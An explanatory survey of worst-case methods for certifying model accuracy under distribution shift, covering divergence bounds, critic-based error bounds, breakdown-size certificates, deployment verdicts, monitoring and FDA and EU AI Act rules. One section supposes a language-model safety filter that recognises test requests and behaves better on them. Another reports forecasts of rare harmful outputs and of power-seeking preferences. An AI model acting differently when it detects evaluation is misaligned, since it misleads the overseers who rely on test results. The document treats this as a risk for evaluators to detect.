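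If experts can put an upper limit of $r$ percentage points on the rise in error for every seen kind, the worst-case error on seen cases rises by at most $r$. Otherwise, the reviewer can count the affected cases as unseen. This is safe but raises the bound, which would exceed 50% if all English requests were treated this way.

### Bounding new cases with a distance

The unseen-fraction bound requires experts to estimate $u$. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, instead limit the *Hellinger distance* $\rho$ between the old and new populations. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of each kind of case before and after the shift,

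$$\rho^2 = 1-\sum_k \sqrt{p_k\,q_k}.$$

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the populations have nothing in common. Unlike a limit on the density ratio, it allows some new kinds of case. With $s = \rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, their bound for a model with error rate $e$ simplifies to

$$e + s(1-2e) + 2\sqrt{s(1-s)\,e(1-e)},$$

as long as $s$ is at most $1-e$.

If a fraction $u$ of the deployment population is new and the rest has the same mix as the test set, $s$ equals $u$. For the safety filter with 5% new requests and no change in languages, the Hellinger bound is 15.1% and the unseen-fraction bound is 7.9%. If the languages also shift to an even split, the bounds rise to 28.6% and 9.3%. The Hellinger bounds are higher because they cover every shift of the same Hellinger distance, including one that makes the requests the filter already misses more common. Like the joint-shift formulas,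 the Hellinger bound uses nothing about the model except its error rate.

Weber and colleagues tested the bound on 100,000 random mixes of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from Yelp reviews. Some mixes included classes absent from the original data. The bound held, but it was clearly higher than the actual error. Random mixes rarely include the worst possible mix, and the bound also covers other kinds of shift.

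The bound was much tighter for a classifier that had learned to sort handwritten digits by their colour. The researchers gradually added digits with the colours reversed, on which the classifier failed. This is close to the worst case the formula allows, since the bound for a model with no errors on the original data is $u$.

To use the method, a reviewer needs a limit on the Hellinger distance, but Weber and colleagues say that estimating this distance from samples of realistic data is still largely an open problem.

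### Small changes to every case

If a new camera made every photograph slightly redder, no new photograph would be identical to an old one, so the Hellinger distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to divergences in general and uses Wasserstein distance instead, which counts a small change to every photograph as a small shift.

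Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard formula for the worst-case loss when the average case may move by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{x}\big(\ell(x)-\lambda\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)\right\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving a case by one unit. Moving a case lowers accuracy only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the reviewer needs the distance from each test case to the nearest input that the model gets wrong.

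Suppose the filter misses 30 of 1,000 test requests. It would miss another 40 if one word in each were changed, and another 100 if two words in each were changed. If users change an average of 0.1 words per request, they can change 100 words in total. In the worst case, they change one word in each of the 40 requests and two words in each of 30 of the 100. The filter then misses 100 requests, or 10%. The formula gives the same answer with a penalty of 0.5 per changed word.

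This estimate assumes that the reworded requests are still harmful and that the number of changed words sensibly measures distance. A translation into Swahili changes every word, so a small limit on changed words excludes it. The reviewer also has to find the nearest rewording that the filter gets wrong for each case. A search that misses some of these makes the filter look safer than it is.

Many researchers set $\varepsilon$ to cover only sampling error, using a formula that Guo says can be pessimistic when there are many variables. Guo instead uses a model to predict $\varepsilon$ and checks the predictions against held-out data. In experiments on stock ordering and investment, this calibration often made the sets more reliable, but it didn't consistently make them smaller or improve decisions. A reviewer can't do this calibration without deployment data.

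### Altering and reweighting together

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let cases move and also become more or less common. They look for the cheapest combination that raises the loss to a chosen level. For accuracy, this gives a *breakdown size*, the smallest shift that takes the model below the accuracy the reviewer requires. If case $i$ moves a distance $d_i$ and gets density ratio $w_i$, the cost of a shift is the average of

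$$\theta_1\,w_i\,d_i + \theta_2\,\phi(w_i),$$

where $\phi(w)$ can be $(w-1)^2$, as in chi-square divergence. The numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the prices of moving and reweighting. An infinite $\theta_1$ allows only reweighting, and an infinite $\theta_2$ allows only movement.

The filter's miss rate can reach 10% if users change an average of 0.1 words per request, or if the requests it already misses become 3.3 times as common. A combination of smaller changes of both kinds may reach the same rate with a smaller total shift, depending on how heavily each kind is weighted. The test data can't determine these weights, because they reflect a judgement about which changes are more likely.

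Blanchet and colleagues compared three neural networks that predict income from California census data. Two were trained with robust methods, and both were more stable than the one trained ordinarily. The first method, which trains on altered inputs, did better when the evaluation penalised altering inputs lightly. The second, which gives more weight to cases with high losses, did better when reweighting was penalised lightly. A model that does well under reweighting may therefore not be the best choice for a population with new kinds of case.

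The analysis also let only one feature shift at a time. Both an ordinary neural network and a simpler linear model were sensitive to the variable recording whether a person was American Indian. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. The analysis pointed to a real weakness, though a reviewer could also have found it by calculating accuracy for each group.

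### Certificates for models with randomised inputs

For a loss that changes gradually, the Wasserstein worst case is at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss's maximum rate of change. Accuracy has no maximum rate of change, since a tiny change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Two similar images then have overlapping sets of noisy versions, so the model's chance of being right is similar for both.

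Let $\psi(d)$ be an upper limit on the total variation between the noisy versions of two images a distance $d$ apart. The chance of a right answer can differ by at most $\psi(d)$ for that pair. If $\psi$ rises ever more slowly with distance, averaging over all pairs shows that accuracy can fall by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

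An average movement of $0.1\sigma$ reduces accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and one of $0.5\sigma$ reduces it by at most 20. More noise lowers these limits but can also reduce the model's accuracy before any shift.

The noise can apply to properties such as colour instead of individual pixels. Kumar and colleagues randomly rescale the red, green and blue in CIFAR-10 images and measure distance by the size of the rescaling. A version that picks one colour channel at random has a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Calculating a certificate takes about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

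The guarantee covers only the chosen type of change and assumes that the right answer stays the same, so it doesn't cover a photograph of a new kind of object. It also applies only to the randomised model, so a hospital that uses the original model without noise doesn't get the guarantee.

### Unlabelled data from the deployment

A deployment site may supply cases without their correct answers. *Mandoline* (2021) uses these cases to estimate density ratios. Comparing raw text or images is difficult because the test data and the deployment cases may hardly overlap. Users therefore write rules that sort cases into slices, such as requests that mention medicine, and the method reweights the test data to match how common the slices are in deployment. On language and image tasks, it did better than standard ways of estimating density ratios. However, it assumes that the slices capture the shift,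 and a new kind of case can fall into a familiar slice, as the Swahili request did.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses unlabelled data to bound the model's error on the deployment cases. The method trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on the test cases and disagree with it on the deployment cases. If a simple critic can do both, the test data don't rule out that the critic is right and the model is wrong on the deployment cases where they disagree.

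Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on the test set, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of test cases and 25% of deployment cases. The bound is $10 + (25-4) = 31\%$, plus a margin for sampling error. With $n_S$ test cases, $n_T$ deployment cases and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

For 5,000 cases of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, this adds 4.8 points, so the error is at most about 36%.

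The method assumes that the model's real error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this is the same as assuming that the bound holds, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. They justify this assumption by arguing that the critic is trained to disagree with the model, while the real answers are not chosen to do so. They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks against four ways of estimating error from a model's confidence, two of which are in the table.

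| Method | Average gap from the true error | True error within the predicted error | Same, after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using the model's output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18.3% |
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Domain-adversarial training makes the two populations look alike to the model. This makes it hard for a critic to agree on one population and disagree on the other, so the bound can be too low. The first two columns cover models trained without it. The confidence methods aim for an accurate estimate rather than a bound, but they still underestimated the error in at least 70% of cases. The comparison predates the class-by-class method of Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), so it may not reflect the best current estimates.

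Newer work addresses two weaknesses of the critic method. *ODD* (2025) adds a term for changes in the correct answer for the same input. The term is zero if no answers change, but a reviewer can't measure it without deployment labels. *ODD* also accounts for how much the two populations overlap. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines the critic's training, which uses a substitute loss because disagreement is hard to maximise directly. If the substitute is inconsistent, even unlimited data may not produce the critic that disagrees most, and the bound can again be too low.

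### Language models and the mix of prompts

A language model's benchmark score depends on the prompts the benchmark's designers chose. In the safety-filter example, the first filter misses 3% of harmful requests in the test set. A second filter that misses 4% in every language does worse on that test set, but better wherever other languages make up more than 40% of harmful requests. Reweighting can correct for recorded differences such as language, but not for unrecorded differences in wording.

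*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem. A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests, but users may send it billions. Even if the mix of requests stays the same, behaviour too rare to appear in the test can appear in use.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so Jones and colleagues work with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They assume that for large $n$, $-\log q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. They fit this power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to larger $n$.

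For example, suppose the top 1% of requests have an elicitation probability $q$ of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Then $-\log q$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the fraction of requests shrinks tenfold, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of requests, $n$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
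| Elicitation probability, $q(n)$ | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 5.4% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. These large factors mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

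Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. The models all date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the forecasting method than about the risks of current models.

Jones and colleagues also varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before users write to it. They chose test sets in which no system prompt made the model prefer a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. They then forecast how often prompts in a larger set would produce this preference, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A model's behaviour on one set of system prompts can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

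The forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. A reviewer can relax this assumption if no kind of request is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the test data. The fraction of requests above any given elicitation probability can then grow by at most a factor of $w$, so $q(wn)$ is an upper limit on the forecast for $n$ deployment requests. With 100,000 requests and $w = 10$, the forecast in the example rises from 2.1% to 5.4%. This adjustment does not cover new types of attack, and Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

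### Models that recognise a test

A language model might also behave differently if clues in the prompt, such as an artificial scenario or the format of a well-known benchmark, reveal that it is being tested. The sepsis models had no such clues, because they received only a patient's measurements and test orders.

Suppose the safety filter is a language model that recognises 40% of the test requests as tests and blocks all of those. Its 3% overall miss rate comes from the other 60%, of which it misses 5%. If it recognises no requests in deployment as tests, and the unrecognised test requests are typical of real ones, its miss rate there will be 5%. Reweighting the test data by language or topic would not reveal this, because the filter's error rate on the same request would differ between testing and real use.

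If the filter identifies every test request as a test, the test set contains no examples of how it behaves on requests it classifies as real. The unseen fraction $u$ is then 1, and the assumption-free bound is 100%. A larger test set of the same kind would not lower the bound. The reviewer needs either test requests that the filter can't distinguish from real ones, such as past user requests replayed in their original format, or labelled results from monitoring after approval.

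## Reaching a verdict on deployment

The reviewer can also run the worst-case calculation in reverse. They start with the accuracy that buyers require and look for the breakdown size, which is the smallest shift that takes the model below that accuracy. Experts then judge whether a shift that large could happen.

In the invented hospital, let $a$ and $b$ be the proportions of groups A and B that doctors test. If only testing changes, the model's error rate in percent is

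$$12.5 + 12.5\,a - 5\,b ,$$

which gives 12% at the current rates of 20% and 60%. Suppose the buyers require 80% accuracy. The error rate exceeds 20% only if $a > 0.6 + 0.4b$, so doctors would have to test more than 60% of group A, whatever they did in group B. The panel put the highest plausible rate for A at 40%, so no hospital within its range takes the model below 80%.

The breakdown size, expressed as a subpopulation share, is one third. In the worst third of the patients, doctors test 60% of A and nobody in B, and the model gets 20% of each group wrong. The reviewer can draw the whole boundary between passing and failing when there are only two testing rates, but needs a single number when there are dozens of variables. Researchers have proposed three such numbers.

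### The subpopulation certificate

Li, Namkoong and Xia look for the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. With $\bar\ell$ for the highest acceptable loss, their certificate is

$$1-\alpha^* = \inf\{\,1-\alpha \,:\, R_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\}.$$

The certificate is the smallest subpopulation share at which the model's worst-case average loss is still acceptable, so a smaller certificate means a more robust model. The worst-case loss can't fall as the share shrinks, so the reviewer can find the certificate by bisection. They estimate the loss at a share of 0.5, try 0.25 if it is acceptable or 0.75 if it isn't, and keep halving the interval that contains the certificate. Li, Namkoong and Xia do this with their two-stage estimator, which doesn't hold any variables fixed. A reviewer who needs to hold some fixed can run the same search with Subbaswamy and colleagues'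 corrected estimate.

If both group and testing may shift in the invented hospital, the certificate for 80% accuracy is 0.4. The worst 400 of the 1,000 patients are the 100 tested patients in A, the 200 untested patients in B and 100 of the tested patients in B. The model makes 80 errors on these 400 patients, so its accuracy on them is 80%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia also bound the error in the certificate. Suppose that, with high probability, the estimated worst-case loss at any given share is within $U$ divided by that share of the true value. Then either the true certificate is below a floor that the reviewer chooses, or

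$$\left|\frac{\text{true certificate}}{\text{estimated certificate}} - 1\right| \le \frac{U}{\text{average of } (\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+}.$$

The denominator is the average amount by which the predicted error rates exceed the threshold $\hat\eta$ for selecting patients. In the example, the threshold is 10%, the error rate of tested patients in B, and the average excess is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4$ percentage points. If the worst-case loss at a share of 0.4 is accurate to 2 points, $U$ is 0.8 and the certificate could be wrong by up to 20%. With a floor just above 0.3, the true value is then either between 0.32 and 0.48 or below the floor, which would make the model more robust than estimated. When the predicted error rates hardly differ between patients, the denominator is close to zero and the bound is too large to be informative.

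Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest judging whether a certificate is small enough by comparing it with the size of a group that matters. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the total, so a certificate of 0.05 or less would cover every group of that size. This comparison works for a reviewer who wants to protect existing groups of patients, but it doesn't show whether another hospital's ordering habits could be as unusual as those in the worst 5%.

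### The s-value and the stability measure

The other two versions measure the shift by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, study statistical quantities such as a regression slope or an average treatment effect. They find the smallest shift that brings the quantity to zero and report $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence of that shift. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to bring the quantity to zero, and an s-value of 0 means no shift can.

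The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same regression slope and the same p-value, but their s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. A moderate shift could therefore reduce the slope to zero in the first two datasets, but no shift could do so in the other two.

A reviewer can apply the s-value to accuracy by taking the quantity to be the expected loss minus the acceptable loss. The search over all distributions then reduces to a search for one number $\lambda$:

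$$s = \inf_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\lambda(\ell-\bar\ell)}\right].$$

The *directional* s-value allows only chosen variables to shift and replaces the loss $\ell$ with the predicted error rate $\hat\mu$ for patients with the same values of those variables. Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the largest error in the predictions shrinks to zero.

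Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, report the divergence itself. Their *stability* at an acceptable loss $y$ is

$$I_y = \inf_Q\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\} = \sup_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\lambda \ell}\right]\right\}.$$

The estimator replaces the expectation with an average over the test cases. The two formulas give $s = e^{-I_y}$ when $y = \bar\ell$, so the measures always rank models in the same order. For both measures, each patient's density ratio in the nearest failing population is proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell}$, or to $e^{\lambda\hat\mu}$ if only some variables may shift.

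For the invented hospital, with group and testing allowed to shift and 80% accuracy required, the expectation is

$$0.1\,e^{0.10\lambda} + 0.4\,e^{-0.15\lambda} + 0.3\,e^{-0.10\lambda} + 0.2 .$$

It is smallest at $\lambda \approx 9.5$, where it equals 0.67, so the divergence is $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$. In the corresponding population, tested patients in A rise from 10% to 39% of all patients.

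| What may shift | Breakdown share | Stability | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.60 | 0.026 | 0.97 |
| Group and testing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Only testing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The published formulas do not hold the mix of groups constant, so for the last row the reviewer changes them slightly, taking the logarithm of the expectation within each group and averaging the results. The nearest failing hospital then tests 74% of A and 36% of B. With shares as the unit, it tested 60% of A and none of B. Both points are on the boundary $a = 0.6 + 0.4b$, but which point is nearest depends on the unit.

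A rough estimate of the breakdown size does not require a search. Gupta and Rothenhäusler show that for small shifts the divergence is about $g^2/2\sigma^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the current and the acceptable loss and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss. Here the gap is 8 percentage points and the error rates in the four rows have a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so the estimate is 0.49 instead of 0.40. Doubling the gap would roughly quadruple the breakdown size.

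Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. The 0.6 threshold doesn't work well for accuracy. If everything may shift, a model that is 88% accurate has an s-value above 0.6 for any required accuracy higher than about 46%.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on survey data about low-income Americans. They trained three models on data available in 2015 to predict whether a person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They let ten core variables shift and set the acceptable error rate at 44%, about three times the models' actual error.

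| Model | Test error | Stability | Equivalent s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.38 |

LightGBM had the lowest test error and the lowest stability. On surveys from later years, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially, while the random forest and logistic regression held up. LightGBM had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of those visits changed. The stability measure therefore identified the model that failed. But the random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, even though the random forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years. The 0.6 rule would not have flagged any of the three models.

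### The cost of testing for large losses

Estimating the breakdown size takes more data when the acceptable loss is far above the current one. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses without an upper limit, such as waiting times or costs. They consider losses whose tails resemble a gamma distribution with rate $\sigma$ and a shape $k$ between ½ and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee shrinks like

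$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\; \frac{k}{\sigma y}\right)} .$$

When $k$ is close to 1, $\sigma y$ is roughly the acceptable loss as a multiple of the average loss. If the acceptable loss is at most twice the average, the error in the estimate shrinks at the usual rate, and the reviewer needs 4 times as much data to halve the error. At four times the average, they need 16 times as much data, and at six times, 64 times as much. They need more data at these higher multiples because the estimate averages $e^{\lambda\ell}$, and a few extreme losses dominate that average when $\lambda$ is large.

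This slowdown doesn't affect accuracy, because no single loss exceeds 1. But when the drop in accuracy is large, the estimate still effectively relies on fewer patients. With 1,000 test cases and a required accuracy of 80%, the weighted average for the nearest failing population is about as precise as an unweighted average over 480 patients. If the buyers require only 75%, the nearest failing population is further away and the figure drops to about 230.

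### Acceptable loss or plausible range first

Namkoong and colleagues argue that reviewers should start from the acceptable loss because people can't reason about divergences. A hospital can say how many wrong diagnoses it would tolerate, but not whether a divergence of 0.4 is realistic. They compare this approach with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers found the link credible because an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away.

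Starting from the loss also lets one calculation serve buyers with different requirements, since each can look up their own on a curve. A reviewer who only wants to compare two models doesn't need to agree on a range of shifts.

However, the reviewer still has to judge whether a shift of the breakdown size could occur, and a divergence of 0.4 is no easier to judge as a result of the analysis than as an assumption. The reviewer has to convert it back into testing rates, which again requires putting questions to the panel.

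A reviewer who checks only whether the nearest failing population is plausible can also reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the buyers of the invented model require 85% accuracy. The breakdown share is then 0.6, and in the worst 60% of patients doctors test a third of each group. The panel would reject this scenario, because it judged that no hospital considering the model tests less than 40% of B, and the reviewer would approve the model. But the panel's range includes a hospital that tests 40% of both groups, which is a larger shift when measured as a share. The model's accuracy there is 84.5%, below what the buyers require.

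Experts who know the breakdown size also know which answer gets the model approved, so a reviewer who can convene a panel should ask for the range first, calculate the worst accuracy within it, and then report the breakdown size as a margin of safety. For the buyers who require 80%, the model falls short only if doctors test more than 60% of A, and the panel's limit of 40% leaves a margin of 20 percentage points. If no panel can agree on a range, anyone who knows a hospital's two testing rates can still check which side of the boundary $a = 0.6 + 0.4b$ the hospital is on.

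### Choosing a verdict

The reviewer should compare the requirement with the lower confidence limit of the worst-case accuracy, since the estimate could be too high by chance. With 1,000 test cases, the invented model's estimated worst-case accuracy over the panel's range is 84.5%, with a 95% interval from 81.9% to 87.1%. The model therefore passes only if the buyers require a worst-case accuracy of 81.9% or less.

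| Required accuracy | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The lower limit, 81.9%, is high enough | Approve |
| 83% | The estimate is high enough but the lower limit is not | Collect more data |
| 85% | The estimate is too low over the full range, but the lower limit is 85.0% if doctors test at most 25% of A and at least 55% of B | Approve with conditions |
| 90% | Accuracy is below 90% at the original hospital and at all six others with known rates | Refuse |

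More data of the same kind helps only when the estimate meets the requirement but the lower limit doesn't. If the requirement is 83%, increasing the test set from 1,000 cases to about 3,050 would be enough, provided the estimate stayed the same. If the requirement is 85%, a larger test set would probably confirm that the model falls short at the edge of the range, but other kinds of data could change the verdict. Records from more hospitals might show that no hospital combines a high rate in A with a low rate in B, and labelled examples of a missing kind of case can tighten a bound that assumes the model gets every case of that kind wrong.

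A hospital should be able to check whether it meets a condition for deployment. The limits of 25% and 55% are easy to state, but only two of the six other hospitals meet them. If the vendor instead publishes a calculator that takes a hospital's two testing rates and returns the lower limit on the model's accuracy, four of the six reach 85%. The additional two test less of B than the simple condition allows, but they test so little of A that the lower limit is still at least 85%.

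A fixed requirement can be too strict or too lenient if it ignores what happens without the model. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 25% of tested and 15% of untested patients in A, and 20% of tested and 25% of untested patients in B. Within the panel's range, the model's advantage is smallest at the hospital that tests 40% of each group, where its error rate is still 5.5 points lower than the doctors'. At the hospital that tests 60% of A and none of B, the model is only 80% accurate, but the doctors would be 77% accurate, so refusing the model because of its accuracy there would make that hospital's patients worse off. As with the comparison between the sepsis model and qSOFA, the reviewer has to look for the worst case of the difference in loss, here between the model and the doctors.

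The same figures show that the model would harm tested patients in A. It gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 25% for doctors alone, so a sensible condition of deployment is that doctors do not rely on it for those patients.

When doctors make the final decision, the evaluation should compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, describes such studies as the usual main evidence for software that helps doctors read medical images. These studies can provide the loss for each case, and the worst-case calculation is then the same as before.

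### What the review should record

The record should let another reviewer repeat the calculation and see which parts were judgements. For the buyers who require 80%, it could look like this.

| Item | Entry for the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Test data | 1,000 patients from one hospital, with dates and the way staff confirmed diagnoses |
| Fixed variable | Group |
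| Changing variable | Whether a doctor ordered the test |
| Plausible range | At most 40% of A and at least 40% of B, with each expert's answers and the probability the range should have |
| Timing of the range | Date the panel fixed it, whether anyone on the panel had seen the accuracy, and every later change with its reason |
| Required accuracy | 80%, with the name of whoever set it and the date |
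| Worst case | 84.5% (95% interval 81.9% to 87.1%), where doctors test 40% of each group |
| Breakdown size | A share of one third; below 80% only if $a > 0.6 + 0.4b$ |
| Cases the test data lack | Known gaps and the share of patients they could make up |
| Current practice | Doctors' error rates on the same patients |
| Verdict | Approve, with a new review if testing rates leave the range |

The reviewer should record the unit and definition of each size. If they searched for the worst shift, they should also record whether they scored it on cases not used in the search.

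A panel that already knows the accuracy can choose a range of shifts that lets the model pass. If the panel changed the range after seeing the results, the record should give the worst-case accuracy for both the original and the revised range.

The FDA draft has similar safeguards for ordinary validation. It recommends that companies set success criteria before a study and justify them clinically. It also recommends hiding the test data from the model's developers to prevent opportunistic adjustments.

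### Monitoring after approval

The worst-case estimate applies only while the hospital stays within the assumed range. Testing rates are easy to monitor because this doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital tests 25% of group A and sees 200 group A patients each month. If it sets an alarm at an observed rate of 34%, it has about a 96% chance of noticing within a month that the true rate has reached the limit of 40%. False alarms would occur in about 0.2% of months. An alarm set at 40% would miss the change about half the time.

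Leaving the range doesn't mean that the model has failed. Two of the six other hospitals are outside the panel's range, yet the model's expected accuracy is at least 85.4% at both. When rates leave the range, the hospital should first put the new rates into the formula. If the lower limit is still high enough, the hospital can continue using the model while the panel reconsiders the range. If it isn't, the hospital should stop relying on the model for the affected patients.

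The formula assumes that the error rate in each row stays the same, and checking this requires labelled cases. In group A, the model gets 5% of untested patients wrong. If that rate still holds and staff confirm the diagnoses of 100 such patients, there is a less than 3% chance of ten or more errors, so finding that many would justify an investigation. Untested patients are the least likely to have a confirmed diagnosis in their records, so the hospital may have to follow some of them up to get one.

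Monitoring should start on the first day, since the model's own alerts can change which tests doctors order. It should also count cases of kinds that were missing from the test data. Updating the model invalidates the estimate, because the error rates were measured on the old version.

The FDA draft lists causes of declining performance that companies may want to monitor, including changes in patient demographics or disease prevalence, shifts or corruption in the input data, and changes in users' behaviour. Changes in test ordering belong in the last category. The list doesn't specify how large a change should trigger a response, but a plausible range can supply that threshold.

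### What regulators ask for

As of early October 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the EU AI Act requires a worst-case estimate over a set of distributions.

The FDA issued its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and has not finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The final version would still contain recommendations rather than legal duties.

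The draft comes closest to a worst-case analysis when it recommends, depending on the risk, assessing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". That is a fair description of a plausible range, but the passage doesn't specify a shift size or a method of calculation. The draft also says that data from a single site are generally not enough to show that the test population represents the intended one, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

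It recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. A company chooses these subgroups in advance, so the analysis can miss a combination of variables on which the model does badly, or a shift in a variable that isn't on the list. A worst-case estimate would complement the subgroup results, and a company could submit one as evidence of robustness.

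Whether a company has to submit a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. The FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device that takes the De Novo route, and it may make one a condition of premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices.

Under the FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), a company describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make those modifications without submitting each one separately. The plan covers changes to the device, not the population, but a company could use one to prepare for a population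 shift. For example, it could plan to retrain the model if testing rates leave the range, and to repeat the worst-case estimate before releasing the new version.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would make the limits that trigger a response more important. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper is only a basis for discussion and sets no current expectations.

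The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their operating environment. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider could meet part of that duty by publishing accuracy as a function of testing rates, but the Act doesn't specify a shift size or how to calculate the worst case.

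These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. National Law Review (2026) lists medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to a diagnostic model that counts as a medical device.

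Companies can use the method voluntarily in the meantime. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator, though the OECD states that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists.
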